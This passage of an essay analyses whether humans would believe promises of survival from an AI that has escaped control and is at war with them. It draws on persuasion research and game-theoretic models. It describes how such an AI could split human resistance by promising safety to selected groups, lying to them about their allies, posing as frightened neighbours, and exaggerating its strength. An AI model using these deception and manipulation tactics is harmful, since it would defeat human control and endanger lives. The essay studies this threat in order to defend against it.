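Evidence from politics supports some of this caution. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli notes that volunteers in an experiment have already agreed to listen, while voters can ignore a message. One campaign in the 2026 American midterms used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 per cent replied. But an AI that had just shown it could kill millions would easily get people's attention. It would instead have to overcome their initial distrust, which none of these experiments reproduced.

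The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted listeners again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect on donations. This would be less reassuring in a war than in an election campaign, because a garrison that gives up its weapons on the day it is persuaded can't get them back when its doubts return.

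Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that people can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A promise of survival does not fit neatly into either category, because the most important reason for believing it is the AI's future conduct, which nobody can inspect.

### Trust when the answer comes too late

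People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI. For some participants the AI always argued for the right answer, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants came to follow the good adviser 67 per cent of the time and the bad one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the bad adviser persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the good one 38 per cent.

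If an AI promised not to exterminate people, they might not find out that the promise was false until it was too late to act. Even if the AI had given accurate warnings of its own bombardments, people would still have little evidence about whether it would keep this promise, which is the statement it would have most reason to lie about.

False claims don't seem to be much harder to argue for than true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first study, with 1,092 participants, confidence in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it. Trust in AI rose in both groups, slightly more among the people the AI had misled.

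A shift of that size could change whether people comply. If they thought the AI's promise had a 10 per cent chance of holding and their own chance of surviving a war was 20 per cent, raising the first figure by 13.6 points would make surrender look safer. People who thought an AI was probably lying would presumably shift less than people who began undecided about a conspiracy theory.

Costello and colleagues also found that a second conversation, in which an AI corrected the false claims, lowered people's confidence in the conspiracy theories by 19.2 points, to below its original level. In a later study, instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, with little effect on how well it debunked them. People couldn't give that instruction to an AI that had escaped their control, but they could give it to their own AI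 advisers if they still had AI systems they could trust.

Two other experiments suggest that people can come to trust an AI easily. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a chatbot, and a single exchange of messages beforehand raised their cooperation from 49 to 84 per cent, no lower than with a human partner. But these players could retaliate in the next round if the chatbot cheated them, whereas people who had disarmed could not. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 people chatted for a week with one human and one AI that never revealed it was an AI, and they trusted the AI more. An AI at war might persuade more people by posing as many frightened neighbours who had decided to surrender than by speaking for itself.

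### Promises to some people only

An AI needn't convince everyone, so it could promise safety only to the engineers who keep its power stations running, or to one country that stays out of the war. Such promises can be easier to believe than a promise to all of humanity, because the AI may visibly need the engineers and a small group is less likely to build a rival. Later recruits can also see how the AI has treated earlier ones, which gives it a reason to treat them well while it still wants more recruits.

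Collaborators might also believe the AI's promises for a less rational reason, expecting it to betray everyone but them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) points to a similar tendency to accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects oneself.

Political scientists call the use of concessions to pull an opposing alliance apart "selective accommodation", and *The Theory of Selective Accommodation* describes how promises to some members create diverging pressures within the alliance. *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) analyses such tactics partly through the stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can safely catch a hare alone. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) shows that when lawsuits involve fixed costs, one defendant can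 get many plaintiffs to settle for less than their claims are jointly worth. The problem is worse when there are more plaintiffs or when the defendant approaches them one after another.

A promise to spare some people can backfire on the AI because it implies that the rest may not be spared. The people left out have no reason to comply and will probably fight harder.

### Three groups that disagree

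People will differ in their estimates of *q*, the chance that the AI keeps its promise, and *r*, the chance of surviving if they resist. A country that has traded peacefully with the AI may trust it more than one it has bombed, and a general who knows of a secret weapon may estimate a higher *r* than a civilian does.

Suppose humanity consists of three equally strong groups. If all three fight, they have a 45 per cent chance of winning. If two fight, the chance is 25 per cent, and if only one fights, it is 5 per cent. A victory saves everyone, including groups that complied, but groups that fight and lose die. Group A thinks the AI's promise is 30 per cent likely to hold, B thinks 25 per cent, and C thinks 2 per cent.

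If A fights beside the others, its chance of survival is 45 per cent. If it complies while they go on fighting, it survives if they win or, failing that, if the AI keeps its word, which gives 25 + 0.75 × 30, or 47.5 per cent. So A complies. The same comparison for each group in turn gives the trust it needs before it does better by complying:

| Groups still fighting | Chance of winning | A group leaves if its trust exceeds | Who leaves |
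|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 45% | 27% | A |
| B and C | 25% | 21% | B |
| C | 5% | 5% | Nobody |

C fights alone, with a 5 per cent chance of winning. If the AI is an eliminator, that is now everyone's chance of survival, down from 45 per cent. Had A's trust been 25 per cent instead of 30, all three would have fought. The AI needed to move only one group by a little under two points. *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* (Chan, 2025) finds a similar sequence in a large class of contracts, where the best scheme ranks the parties and wins them over in order.

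Group A could avoid this by foreseeing that B would follow. It would then estimate its chance of survival after complying at 5 + 0.95 × 30, or 33.5 per cent, and would keep fighting. The AI could respond by lying about the other groups. Suppose A and B both put their trust in the AI at 25 per cent, and each wrongly believes that the other has secretly made a deal. Each then thinks C is its only remaining ally, so 21 per cent trust is enough, and both comply. The AI has made their allies seem less reliable, perhaps with the help of those frightened neighbours, without making itself seem any more honest.

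Pessimism about the war makes a group more willing to leave the fight, just as trust in the AI does. If B put its chance of winning alongside C at 35 per cent instead of 25, it would need 32 per cent trust in the AI to leave, so it would keep fighting. An AI could therefore split the resistance by exaggerating its strength to the group least able to check. The groups could protect themselves by keeping reliable communications and helping whichever of them was under most pressure. Che and Spier find that plaintiffs, too, can do better by paying one another.

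If the AI killed A's people as soon as they disarmed, B and C would have good reason to fight together, with a 25 per cent chance of winning. An eliminator would therefore rather wait. But even a betrayal that everyone saw might not convince B and C that the AI was an eliminator, since the AI could blame a rival system or say that A had broken the terms. Suppose 5 per cent of promise-keepers would appear to have committed such a massacre, through accident or someone else's act, and 20 per cent of eliminators would commit one this early. Seeing it should lower B's trust in the AI from 25 to about 8 per cent, which is too low for B to surrender while C is fighting beside it. If the AI had already defeated C, B would need only 5 per cent trust, and surrender would still look like the better choice.

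### Why an honest AI might not be believed

People who know how persuasive AI systems are might decide, with good reason, to discount everything an AI says. The better an AI is at arguing for any claim, the weaker the evidence its arguments provide. If an AI that meant to eliminate humans and one that meant to keep its promise would each convince 80 per cent of listeners, being convinced is no evidence of which one is speaking. Someone who began by giving the AI a 10 per cent chance of keeping its promise should still give it 10 per cent afterwards, however strongly she feels that it has answered her doubts.

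Experiments suggest that people discount a persuader when they know its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot trying to change their views on a policy. It moved them by 12.6 points when they had no notice and by 13.1 when a label told them it was an AI, which nearly all of them had realised anyway. When they also saw its instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points, and they rated it colder and more manipulative. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand found that a short warning about AI persuasion cut changes in belief by about 48 per cent among 3,208 Americans. The warning had no significant effect on their general trust in AI, but Orchinik and Rand leave open how it would affect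 persuasion that serves the listener's interests.

Other warnings have had less effect. In the shopping experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an explicit warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the chatbot's success rate by 5.7 percentage points, to 55.5 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. The labels in the study of sycophantic AI, which flatters its users, changed what people thought of the system but not how much its advice swayed them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites earlier work in which warnings made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular falsehoods. That combination would most harm the credibility of an honest AI, because people would trust it less while still being deceived by a dishonest one.

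A warning that makes promise-keeping and lying AIs equally less persuasive doesn't help people tell them apart. Suppose either kind would persuade 60 per cent of people to surrender, and a warning lowers this to 30 per cent. People who surrender survive only if the AI keeps its promise, while those who resist have a one-in-five chance. For simplicity, assume that one person's choice doesn't change another's odds. If one AI in ten is a promise-keeper, the warning raises the average person's chance of survival from 14 to 17 per cent. If half are promise-keepers, the warning lowers that chance from 38 to 29 per cent. Distrusting all such promises is therefore sensible only when most AIs that would make them are lying.

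An honest AI could try to keep its persuasive skill from influencing people's decision. It could send only short written messages at a human pace, which removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, and let people discuss them without it. It could also avoid appealing to its own character and point only to things people could check themselves, such as whether a weapon they held still worked. An eliminator could accept the same rules, and would if it expected its forgeries to pass. The rules would still help the honest AI, because people would rely on checks that might tell the two apart instead of a conversation that couldn't.
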